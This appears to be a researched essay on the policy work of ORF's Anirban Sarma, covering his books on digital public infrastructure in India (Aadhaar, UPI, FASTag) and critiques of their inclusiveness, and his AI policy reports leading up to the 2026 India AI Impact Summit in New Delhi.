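Saran and Sarma call the present order "capitalism on steroids" but reject the label "anti-capitalist". They expect markets to remain the main way of delivering innovation, and they want governments, companies and citizens to agree on light regulation that keeps firms from preying on users or ignoring local conditions. Their models are the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, and India's DPI. Shared public systems can let a small firm compete with a much larger one. Saran and Sarma also favour "regulatory sandboxes", in which start-ups test products under supervision.

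CEBRI's reviewer finds the proposal compelling but thinks the book oversimplifies the conflict between states and companies. Governments competing with one another provided the money and conditions that let Big Tech firms grow, so the firms' capabilities are partly the result of state choices. This is a serious difficulty for the book's remedy, because giving states more responsibility is not enough if they helped create the problem in pursuit of advantage. India's DPI raises the same concern, since it is also a state project meant to give domestic firms a better chance and India more influence abroad.

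The seventh of the book's eight chapters is about AI. According to Doszpodné Polgár, the authors think machines are unlikely to become conscious but find the growth of their abilities remarkable. The chapter deals mainly with which jobs automation threatens, how workers have protested, and who is liable when a driverless car causes harm. Qadri adds that the authors also ask who is liable for AI agents that act with little human involvement. Elsewhere, they describe AI as a weapon for cybercriminals because it can keep learning from the defences it meets.

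Saran and Sarma want AI rules that can change as the technology does without holding back innovation. They also call for international laws that could be enforced on sovereign states. This is much more ambitious than the light regulation they propose elsewhere, and it conflicts with the principle of sovereignty that they trace to Westphalia. Sarma's experience at the G20, where governments would not fund even a modest forum on data, suggests how difficult such laws would be to establish.

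The authors also ask whether a few companies should control the code of new technologies or whether it should be widely available. CEBRI's reviewer points to DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose openly released model competed with closed ones that had cost far more. This example supports the argument that openness helps competition, but it does not settle the question of misuse, which matters in a book with a chapter on cybercrime.

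The final chapter proposes stronger digital laws and closer cooperation between governments and technology companies. It also proposes rethinking what human identity means, which is hard to turn into policy. Doszpodné Polgár thought the book concentrated on the negative side of the digital age and could have covered more examples of good practice. Sarma's second book of the year is about what he considers one of the best examples.

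### *Decoding Digital Public Infrastructure*

ORF published the volume with the Indian Institute of Management Bangalore. Sarma edited it with Srinivasan R, who chairs the institute's Center for Digital Public Goods, and Pranjal Sharma, an economic analyst and ORF fellow. The book grew out of a one-day meeting in Bangalore in August 2024. The three editors wrote the introduction and conclusion together, and other researchers wrote the chapters on design principles, private provision and competition.

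In their introduction, Srinivasan, Sharma and Sarma (2025) place India between a model in which private platforms own the infrastructure and dominate their markets and one in which the government builds and runs everything. The editors compare India's approach to a railway where the government lays the track and public and private operators run the trains. They claim that DPI has proved its potential for "driving digital inclusion", improving services and protecting rights without losing trust or security.

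Their evidence is mostly about scale. About 1.3 billion people, 96.8% of the population, have an Aadhaar number. The share of Indians over 15 with a bank account rose from 15% in 2011 to 77.5% in 2022, and the editors attribute much of the increase to linking Aadhaar with accounts and payments. UPI carried 70% of digital payment transactions in the 2023–24 financial year. The editors put DPI's contribution to India's economy at 0.9% of GDP in 2022 and cite a projection of 2.9–4.2% by 2030.

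Two of the editors' figures contain slips. They write that UPI had processed 16.6 billion transactions "by October 2024", as if this were a running total, but the chapter on competition gives 16.73 billion for December 2024 alone. They also state that 99.9% of adults have an Aadhaar number and use it at least once a month "as of May 2025", but they cite a July 2022 news report of a claim by the authority that issues the numbers. The systems are enormous on any count, so these slips do not change the general picture. They matter more for the claim about inclusion, because that claim concerns the small percentage of people whom the systems fail.

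#### Road tolls and the data protection law

The editors are more cautious about privacy. India passed its Digital Personal Data Protection Act in August 2023, but when they wrote, the government was still finalising the rules and had not begun to enforce the Act. They expected friction between the Act and systems developed without it, including FASTag.

FASTag is an electronic vehicle tag that lets drivers pay highway tolls without stopping. The editors credit it with reducing congestion and operating costs. But each payment also records where the vehicle was and when. FASTag's operators are adding uses such as parking and fuel, and with each one the records reveal more about the driver's habits. Drivers who accepted the tag to pay tolls have not obviously agreed to let anyone combine those records. The editors conclude that FASTag will have to meet substantial requirements on privacy and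 on keeping data in India, and that these will grow with every new use.

They do not say how it should meet them. Asking for separate consent to each use and deleting toll records after a short time, for example, would protect drivers but make the data less valuable to companies. In their conclusion, the editors warn that regulation "could stifle innovation" and ask for a balance. With FASTag, that balance depends on who may combine the records and for how long, which they leave open.

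#### Competition

The chapter on competition, by Anuradha Sharma and Chandola, is the most critical in the volume. Open systems are meant to let customers switch easily between providers, but PhonePe and Google Pay have over 85% of the UPI market. The National Payments Corporation of India, which runs UPI, has tried to limit each app to 30% but has repeatedly delayed the cap. The corporation also has a legal monopoly on the underlying system, so no rival can replace it with a better one.

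The editors accept these findings in their conclusion and say that such risks "must be mitigated". This weakens the argument Sarma and Saran had made four months earlier in *GeoTechnoGraphy*, that DPI is a successful defence against Big Tech. UPI did end the dominance of card-based payments, but Google is one of the two companies that gained most from it.

In another, less careful chapter, Manisha Rathi and Nandi argue that Aadhaar prevents private monopolies, and give Jio's launch in 2016 as proof. Jio used Aadhaar to sign up customers in ten minutes and, they write, passed 100 million subscribers "within a week". That would be nearly 600,000 an hour, which is not credible. Jio is also a Reliance company, so its rapid rise is a strange example of protection against corporate power. Rathi and Nandi do not mention Reliance's support for ORF.

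### Does India's DPI include people?

Anita Gurumurthy, who directs the Bengaluru non-profit IT for Change, reached almost the opposite conclusion from the editors. The month ORF published the volume, she told a panel in Hyderabad that India's DPI was reproducing social exclusions "on an unprecedented scale" (The News Minute, *'Reimagine digital democracies'*, 2025). Her evidence is in a policy brief from that January, *Recovering the 'Public' in India's Digital Public Infrastructure Strategy*, written with Nandini Chami, Sadhana Sanjay and two other colleagues.

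The brief deals first with welfare. In 2021 the head of the Aadhaar authority claimed that linking 300 schemes to Aadhaar had saved 2.25 trillion rupees by removing "ghost" beneficiaries, people who existed only on paper. Gurumurthy and colleagues say nobody can independently verify this. They cite research on how real beneficiaries can lose out when someone else collects their payment, the shop hands over less than they are owed, or the money goes to an account they did not know they had. Digital delivery has also created new middlemen, though it was meant to remove them, because whoever operates the payment device in a village can demand a cut. The victims have no reliable way to complain, and local officials who might once have helped have less control over the system.

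In healthcare, the complaint is about the terms on which people are included. A researcher interviewed for the brief said that during the pandemic, Indians had to book vaccinations through the Co-WIN portal, which automatically created a digital health ID for them. Gurumurthy and her co-authors call this a "data fee" because people give up their data in return for a service they were already entitled to. Srinivasan and colleagues present the same portal as an important example of a digital public good. Both descriptions can be accurate, since a system can vaccinate a huge population efficiently and still give people no real choice about their data.

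The brief also discusses the government's health insurance scheme for the poorest 40% of the population. Households must verify their identity through Aadhaar to register, but the participating hospitals are concentrated in large cities. Coverage figures therefore cannot establish inclusion, because a villager can have a valid ID and full insurance with no hospital within reach.

The farming case is more speculative. The state of Telangana is building an exchange for agricultural data, partly so that private firms can offer farmers credit. Its rules require consent and let farmers restrict the sharing of their personal data, but provide little protection once the data is anonymised or combined. Gurumurthy and colleagues fear that lenders could use such data to target farmers who are already in debt. The risk is plausible, but they report no case of this happening.

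The evidence supports a narrower claim than Gurumurthy's. The brief is a preliminary draft that relies on case studies, interviews and other people's research. It does not estimate how many people DPI excludes or whether paper systems excluded more, so "unprecedented scale" is unproven. But the welfare findings agree with the studies that Gupta and Nair had put before Sarma's own task force in 2023, and the brief also reports that Aadhaar has worked better where state governments added safeguards for public accountability. Whether people are included depends heavily on what happens when the system makes a mistake, and not on the technology alone.

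The editors do not answer this criticism directly. The brief appears in the volume only in an endnote to the chapter on private provision, which does not discuss its argument. Their closest reply is the idea of "conscience keepers", which they take from Rathi and Nandi. These would be universities, think tanks or non-profits that monitor whether DPI keeps to its principles. They could expose a pattern of wrongful refusals, and IT for Change already does work of this kind, but they could not order anyone to restore a family's food ration.

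The editors' proposals for Aadhaar address the opposite error, payments to people who should not get them. They want to make the system more robust by preventing duplicate registrations and removing ghost identities, but stricter checks can also shut out more people who should be paid. To help those people, Gurumurthy and colleagues propose public access points that also take complaints, and a "citizen data statement", similar to a bank statement, that shows each use of a person's data. India could adopt both without giving up DPI, and both would fit the editors' principle of putting citizens first.

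Srinivasan has since moved somewhat away from the emphasis on numbers. He and Vikas Prabhu, a colleague in Bangalore, argued that scale alone does not show how mature a system is, according to IIM Bangalore's summary, *From scale to ecosystem*. They distinguish between building a system, getting people to adopt it and using it to change the wider economy. They think Aadhaar and UPI have reached the last stage, while other systems are still at an early one. This is a better test than counting users, but a system could pass it and still wrongly refuse people. The test would need a separate count of refusals and of how many the authorities put right.

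## Work on AI and the India AI Impact Summit, 2024–2026

Sarma writes about AI much as he writes about DPI, as a tool for development that too few people can use yet. Most of his work on AI from 2024 to 2026 deals with the data, skills, money and rules that developing countries need to use it. He pays much less attention to the dangers of the most capable systems.

### Essays and an edited volume

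In *High and dry?* (2024), Sarma considered how AI could help to fight desertification, the lasting degradation of land that was once fertile. He wrote the essay alone, for ORF's World Environment Day series in June. In Saudi Arabia, algorithms were analysing satellite images for changes in vegetation, soil moisture and land use, which helped officials decide where to plant trees or manage water differently. Britain, the United States and Australia were using AI-guided drones to plant trees on degraded land. In south-east Spain, a project under Microsoft's "AI for Earth" programme was building models of water supply and demand in farming areas. Sarma credited AI with "unprecedented precision and efficiency", but he gave no figures for land restored or seedlings that survived, so his cases don't show how well the tools work.

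He also named several obstacles. The worst-affected dry regions often have little data and few AI specialists, long projects struggle to get funding, an unstable climate can make a model's predictions unreliable, and strict AI regulation can slow deployment. His main remedy was more open data, including collections of aerial images and environmental records shared across borders. He did not discuss harm from AI itself, such as the water and electricity that data centres consume. He also treated regulation only as an obstacle, although the Think20 task force he co-led that year asked for mandatory assessments and external audits of high-risk AI.

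In January 2025 he and two ORF colleagues edited *India's AI Imperative*, a volume of 15 essays (Nandi, Chandola and Sarma 2025). They noted that international rankings of India's AI capabilities vary widely, from 72nd of 174 countries in an International Monetary Fund index to the top ten of 73 in a Boston Consulting Group study. In most of them, India's strength is its technical workforce, while its infrastructure and regulation lag behind. Sarma's own two chapters are on training an AI workforce and on AI in education. The editors also wrote that AI should help India become a $26 trillion economy by 2027, but the article they cite sets that target for "India@100", the centenary of independence in 2047. The author notes already list Sarma as director of the Centre for Digital Societies, six months before the DPI volume did, which helps to date his promotion.

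A year later the Observer Research Foundation published a review of emerging technologies by Sarma and four colleagues. They expected AI to pose greater risks in 2026 through disinformation, including fraud with deepfakes (realistic fake audio or video), and through its energy use. They wanted agreements on military AI and a shared baseline of values that each country could implement in its own way, but conceded that most international frameworks would still be non-binding.

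Their forecasts are weaker. The review's figure for AI's possible contribution to the world economy in 2030, $15.7 trillion, comes from a 2017 study. In the section on nanotechnology, the five authors suggested that the AI boom was slowing slightly and that the architecture behind ChatGPT might be approaching its limits, which was a poor guide to 2026. By November of that year, *Foreign AI models can turn India into a digital colony*, in Business Standard, described the United States and China as building "runaway supremacy" with extremely powerful models.

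### Twenty-two events, seven recommendations

Sarma's most substantial work on AI policy is *Countdown to the India AI Impact Summit 2026* (Yadav, Heyes and Sarma, 2026), a report that ORF published just before the summit in New Delhi in February 2026. The summit was the fourth in a series that began in Britain in 2023, and the first in a developing country. Sarma wrote the report with Siddharth Yadav and Elizabeth Heyes, who work on technology at ORF Middle East. It draws on 22 events that ORF held between August 2025 and January 2026, eight in India and the rest in Africa, Europe, the Gulf and the United States.

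The three authors summarised the discussions but did not report how many people attended each event or how many supported a proposal, and they rarely attributed a view to a named speaker. They found "emphatic agreement" that AI development should centre on the needs of developing countries. But ORF had invited the participants and chosen themes that matched the summit's priorities, so the agreement is unsurprising and is little evidence of opinion elsewhere.

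India's foreign ministry was a partner in two events in New Delhi, and Indian diplomatic missions were partners in one in Geneva and one in Paris. The Reliance Foundation, the charitable arm of ORF's largest donor, was a partner in two in New York. Basu Chandola, Sarma's co-editor, was seconded to the summit's secretariat at the technology ministry, where he worked on research, drafting and negotiations for the group on human capital, according to the Observer Research Foundation's *Basu Chandola*. The recommendations come from an institution close to the host government, though none of this discredits them.

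Yadav and colleagues made seven:

1. Govern AI through trust and resilience instead of relying only on fixed compliance rules.
2. Build local data protection, to limit the extraction of data from developing countries.
3. Invest in skills, and count people who combine AI literacy with knowledge of another field as AI talent.
4. Use India's huge population of users to develop and test applications of AI.
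5. Build AI on open, interoperable DPI.
6. Plan AI infrastructure together with energy and water supplies.
7. Form coalitions between middle powers, such as India, Brazil and Japan, and other developing countries.

### Testing AI where people use it

The first recommendation is based on the observation that AI safety has no universal "gold standards". Participants in Abu Dhabi preferred context-specific, interoperable validation frameworks over a single global standard. Those in Barcelona and Johannesburg warned against copying another country's regulations wholesale. They wanted rules that depend on how AI is used, are proportionate to actual harms and do not overwhelm small firms. One method is the regulatory sandbox, which *GeoTechnoGraphy* also favours.

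Testing by use case is sensible for many products. A tool that detects disease reliably in a European hospital may fail in an Indian village clinic, where the patients, equipment and records differ, and a European certificate would not reveal the problem. But this approach works poorly for general-purpose models. If a model can help someone break into computer networks, it keeps that ability whether a school or a bank deploys it, and neither one's tests are likely to cover it. Someone has to test the model itself, which is expensive, so a developing country gains from sharing the work. Rules that respond to actual harms also come late when the first serious harm could be very large.

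Yadav and colleagues ask for accountability but do not repeat the call for mandatory external audits that Sarma's task force made in 2024. *Countdown* compiles other people's discussions, so the omission does not prove that he changed his mind.

### Data, consent and DPI

The second and fifth recommendations both concern data. Companies elsewhere train models on data that people in developing countries produce, and the profits and strategic advantages go elsewhere too. Yadav and colleagues warn that these countries could become "mere data suppliers" that still depend on foreign models. They want national laws that state what consent a company needs before it trains a model on personal data. They also want rules for newer kinds of data, such as synthetic data, which a computer generates to resemble real records.

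DPI is supposed to let countries use their data themselves. The fullest argument for this came from a roundtable in Dubai. Each time someone makes a digital payment or proves their identity, the system creates a record in a standard format. Developers could train models on large numbers of these records, for instance to recognise fraudulent payments, and then offer the resulting service through the same system. Sarma had made a shorter version of this argument in his outlook for 2024, so *Countdown* probably reflects his own view on this point.

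The authors ask for "robust consent and data-sharing mechanisms" but do not set out how they would work. People gave the data for another purpose, as with FASTag's toll records, and those who depend on a service may not be free to refuse. Deleting a record also does not remove what a model has already learned from it. A workable law would have to require separate permission for training, keep the service available to those who refuse, and set a rule for models already trained on data that someone has withdrawn.

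Yadav and colleagues also expect DPI data to make AI more accurate by reflecting local realities. The improvement would mainly help people whom DPI already serves well. Much of the criticism of India's systems concerns people they wrongly exclude. These people leave fewer records, so a model trained on DPI data could repeat the exclusion.

### Proposals from Cairo and Johannesburg

Some of the most concrete ideas in *Countdown* came from a roundtable in Cairo in November 2025 and are not among its seven recommendations. Participants proposed two funds. A Global AI Infrastructure Fund would support AI development in poorer countries and help prevent wealthy nations and established companies from monopolising computing power and large models. A Multilingual AI Fund would presumably pay for work in languages that offer companies little profit. They also imagined a regional alliance in the Middle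 East and North Africa that would pool energy, talent, data and industry.

Ten days later, a Think20 roundtable in Johannesburg proposed an AI Transparency Forum modelled on the Financial Stability Board, the international body that monitors the financial system and coordinates national regulators. The board cannot impose rules, so it relies on its members to adopt its recommendations and on peer pressure if they do not. This model is realistic for AI because few governments would give an international body legal power over their companies. But financial regulators already had powers over banks and access to their books, while many governments have no comparable authority over AI developers.

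Yadav and colleagues give each proposal a sentence or less and do not say how large the funds would be, who would pay for them, or what developers would have to disclose to the forum. G20 governments had already turned down Data20, a much cheaper body, for lack of resources, so the funds look especially unlikely without a named donor.

The recommendation on energy is more detailed. Participants in Nagpur compared the power and water needs of data centres with India's net-zero commitments. Those in Abu Dhabi cited the United Arab Emirates as a model because it includes AI in its national energy planning and is investing in small nuclear reactors. Yadav and colleagues recommend planning standards that link new computing capacity to energy security, water security and disaster preparedness. This fills a gap in Sarma's desertification essay, since a data centre in a dry region can compete for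 the water that an AI irrigation tool is meant to save.

### Build models or deploy them?

The fourth recommendation is the most disputed. Yadav and colleagues want India to become the world's "use-case capital", where developers adapt AI to many languages, low incomes and weak infrastructure, then export what works to similar countries. They advise this "rather than competing in a frontier model race it need not win". Frontier models are the most capable AI models at a given time.

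Vivek Raghavan, co-founder of the Indian model developer Sarvam AI, has argued for the opposite emphasis. He warned in October 2026 that India could become a "digital colony" if it depended on foreign AI, according to Hindustan Times' *Sarvam AI co-founder warns India risks becoming a 'digital colony'* (2026). He expanded on this at the Bengaluru Tech Summit in November, where Business Standard reported him saying that a user's query leaves the country and helps to train a foreign model, which improves and attracts more users. He compared this to colonial India exporting cotton and importing cloth, and therefore saw no reason for pride in India being the largest user of ChatGPT.

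Raghavan has a commercial interest, since Sarvam sells the domestic alternative. In 2026 it released a model with 105 billion parameters, the numbers a model adjusts during training, and it plans one with a trillion. Yet his warning is close to the second recommendation in *Countdown*, on data extraction. If India follows the fourth recommendation by spreading foreign models to hundreds of millions of people, it could worsen the problem that the second describes.

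Sarvam does not treat building and deploying as strict alternatives either. Its other co-founder, Pratyush Kumar, predicted that India would lead in adoption and scale over the next decade, in Business Standard's *India will lead in AI adoption, scale over next decade* (2026). In November the company began offering foreign models as well as its own, on computers in India. Sridharan and Venkatanarayanan noted in *India Wants AI Champions, Where is Its AI Industry?* that these include Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Some critics objected because the government had given Sarvam preferential access to computing. The two writers thought it was more important to ask why India's policies had made the move a sensible business choice.

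Raghavan's phrase combines two problems that Sarvam's service shows are separate. The first is keeping users' data in India, which can be done fairly cheaply by running a downloaded model there. The second is dependence on supply, because India can keep a model it has already downloaded but cannot make a foreign company or government release the next one.

ORF's vice president, Rudra Chaudhuri, gave its latest answer in December 2026. In Webindia123's *India poised to become global model for large-scale AI adoption* (2026), he compared models to engines that are useless without roads, and predicted that models would become commodities whether they were Chinese, French or American. If he is right, India can switch suppliers and dependence becomes less dangerous. But the discussion points at ORF's own event in Menlo Park, California, a year earlier included a widening performance gap between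 open-source and proprietary models, and a country can buy the best models only while someone is willing to sell them.

The case against racing to the frontier is still strong for a country with many other needs, and most of the benefits that Yadav and colleagues want, in schools, clinics and farms, do not require India to own the world's best model. But India still needs the ability to build models, with enough skill and computing power to adapt open models, check foreign ones and keep essential services running if a supplier withdraws. The seventh recommendation partly reflects this need, as its coalitions are meant to protect members from limits that the United States or China might set.

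### What the summit adopted

The summit produced a declaration, several voluntary schemes and large investment pledges. Fortune (2026) reported that 88 countries and international organisations, including the United States and China, had adopted the non-binding declaration, and judged the week "thinner on binding commitments" than on investment. Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2026), in *For People, Planet, and Progress*, later counted 92 countries, the European Union and a UN agricultural fund as adopters. They work at Carnegie India, a think tank that partnered with ORF on two of the 22 events, and view the summit favourably.

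The summit's outcomes match *Countdown* most closely on deployment. The summit launched a Global AI Impact Commons, a platform where countries can find applications that worked elsewhere and adapt them, much like the knowledge exchanges Yadav and colleagues wanted. The working groups also produced frameworks for training workers and principles for energy-efficient AI. Thirteen developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Sarvam, promised to strengthen testing of their models in under-represented languages and cultural settings. This supports the idea of validation in context, though the companies are responsible for checking themselves.

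Singh and colleagues' account of the summit's main results does not include several other recommendations. It lists nothing on consent for training data, no commitment to build AI on DPI, and neither the Cairo funds nor the Johannesburg forum. The companies agreed to publish anonymous, aggregated findings on how people use their systems, which gives governments information about usage but does not limit what companies collect. The nearest substitute for the funds is a Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI, which promotes access to computing, data and models. It is voluntary, and only 25 countries and organisations endorsed it.

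India chose both to deploy AI and to build it. It announced a target of having 100,000 graphics processors, the chips used to train and run AI, by the end of 2026. This target goes further than the fourth recommendation and is closer to what Raghavan wants.

The overlaps are weak evidence that ORF influenced the outcome. The summit's organisers had chosen its seven themes before *Countdown* appeared, and ORF had planned its events around them. Governments were also negotiating the text themselves. A revised draft, the Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), still has a blank for the number of countries. According to the preamble in the Embassy of India, Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026), AI fulfils its promise only when humanity shares the benefits, a claim broad enough to agree with almost any of the seven recommendations. ORF more plausibly had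 influence through Chandola's secondment, but that concerned only one working group.

### Safety, and Sarma's activity since the summit

The New Delhi declaration did not bear out Yadav and colleagues' expectation that AI safety would remain important as the summits turned towards impact. Singh and colleagues counted 15 references to AI safety in the 2023 declaration, 14 in 2024, six in 2025 and none in New Delhi, where governments wrote of "secure and trusted AI" instead. The change of wording probably helped persuade the United States and Britain to sign, after both had refused in Paris a year earlier. One working group at the summit, however, proposed an AI Safety Commons, a shared repository for testing and evaluating AI in developing countries, which would serve the first recommendation in *Countdown* well if governments build it.

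Sarma's stated concerns about AI are disinformation, fraud, energy use, military applications, data extraction and dependence on a few suppliers. The desertification essay, the 2025 editors' note, the January 2026 review and *Countdown* contain no statement from him on loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system, or on the risk that AI could cause a global catastrophe. Participants at ORF's Geneva event on AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, came closest to these subjects when they considered how failures might spread through connected agents, including ones that their operators had abandoned. They treated this as a cybersecurity problem, and *Countdown* does not attribute the point to Sarma. None of the four texts set out to assess these larger dangers, so his silence in them does not show that he dismisses the dangers.

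*Countdown* and the January review, which ORF's Middle East site carried the same month, are the latest dated publications by Sarma that have been found. ORF held ten events during the week of the summit, on subjects that included AI in DPI, data marketplaces and the spread of AI to whole populations, but the programme in the Observer Research Foundation's *India AI Impact Summit Week* (2026) does not list speakers. No talk, interview or article by Sarma from after February 2026 has been found, though he may well have produced some. ORF's most recent position on deployment comes from Chaudhuri's remarks in December, not from Sarma.
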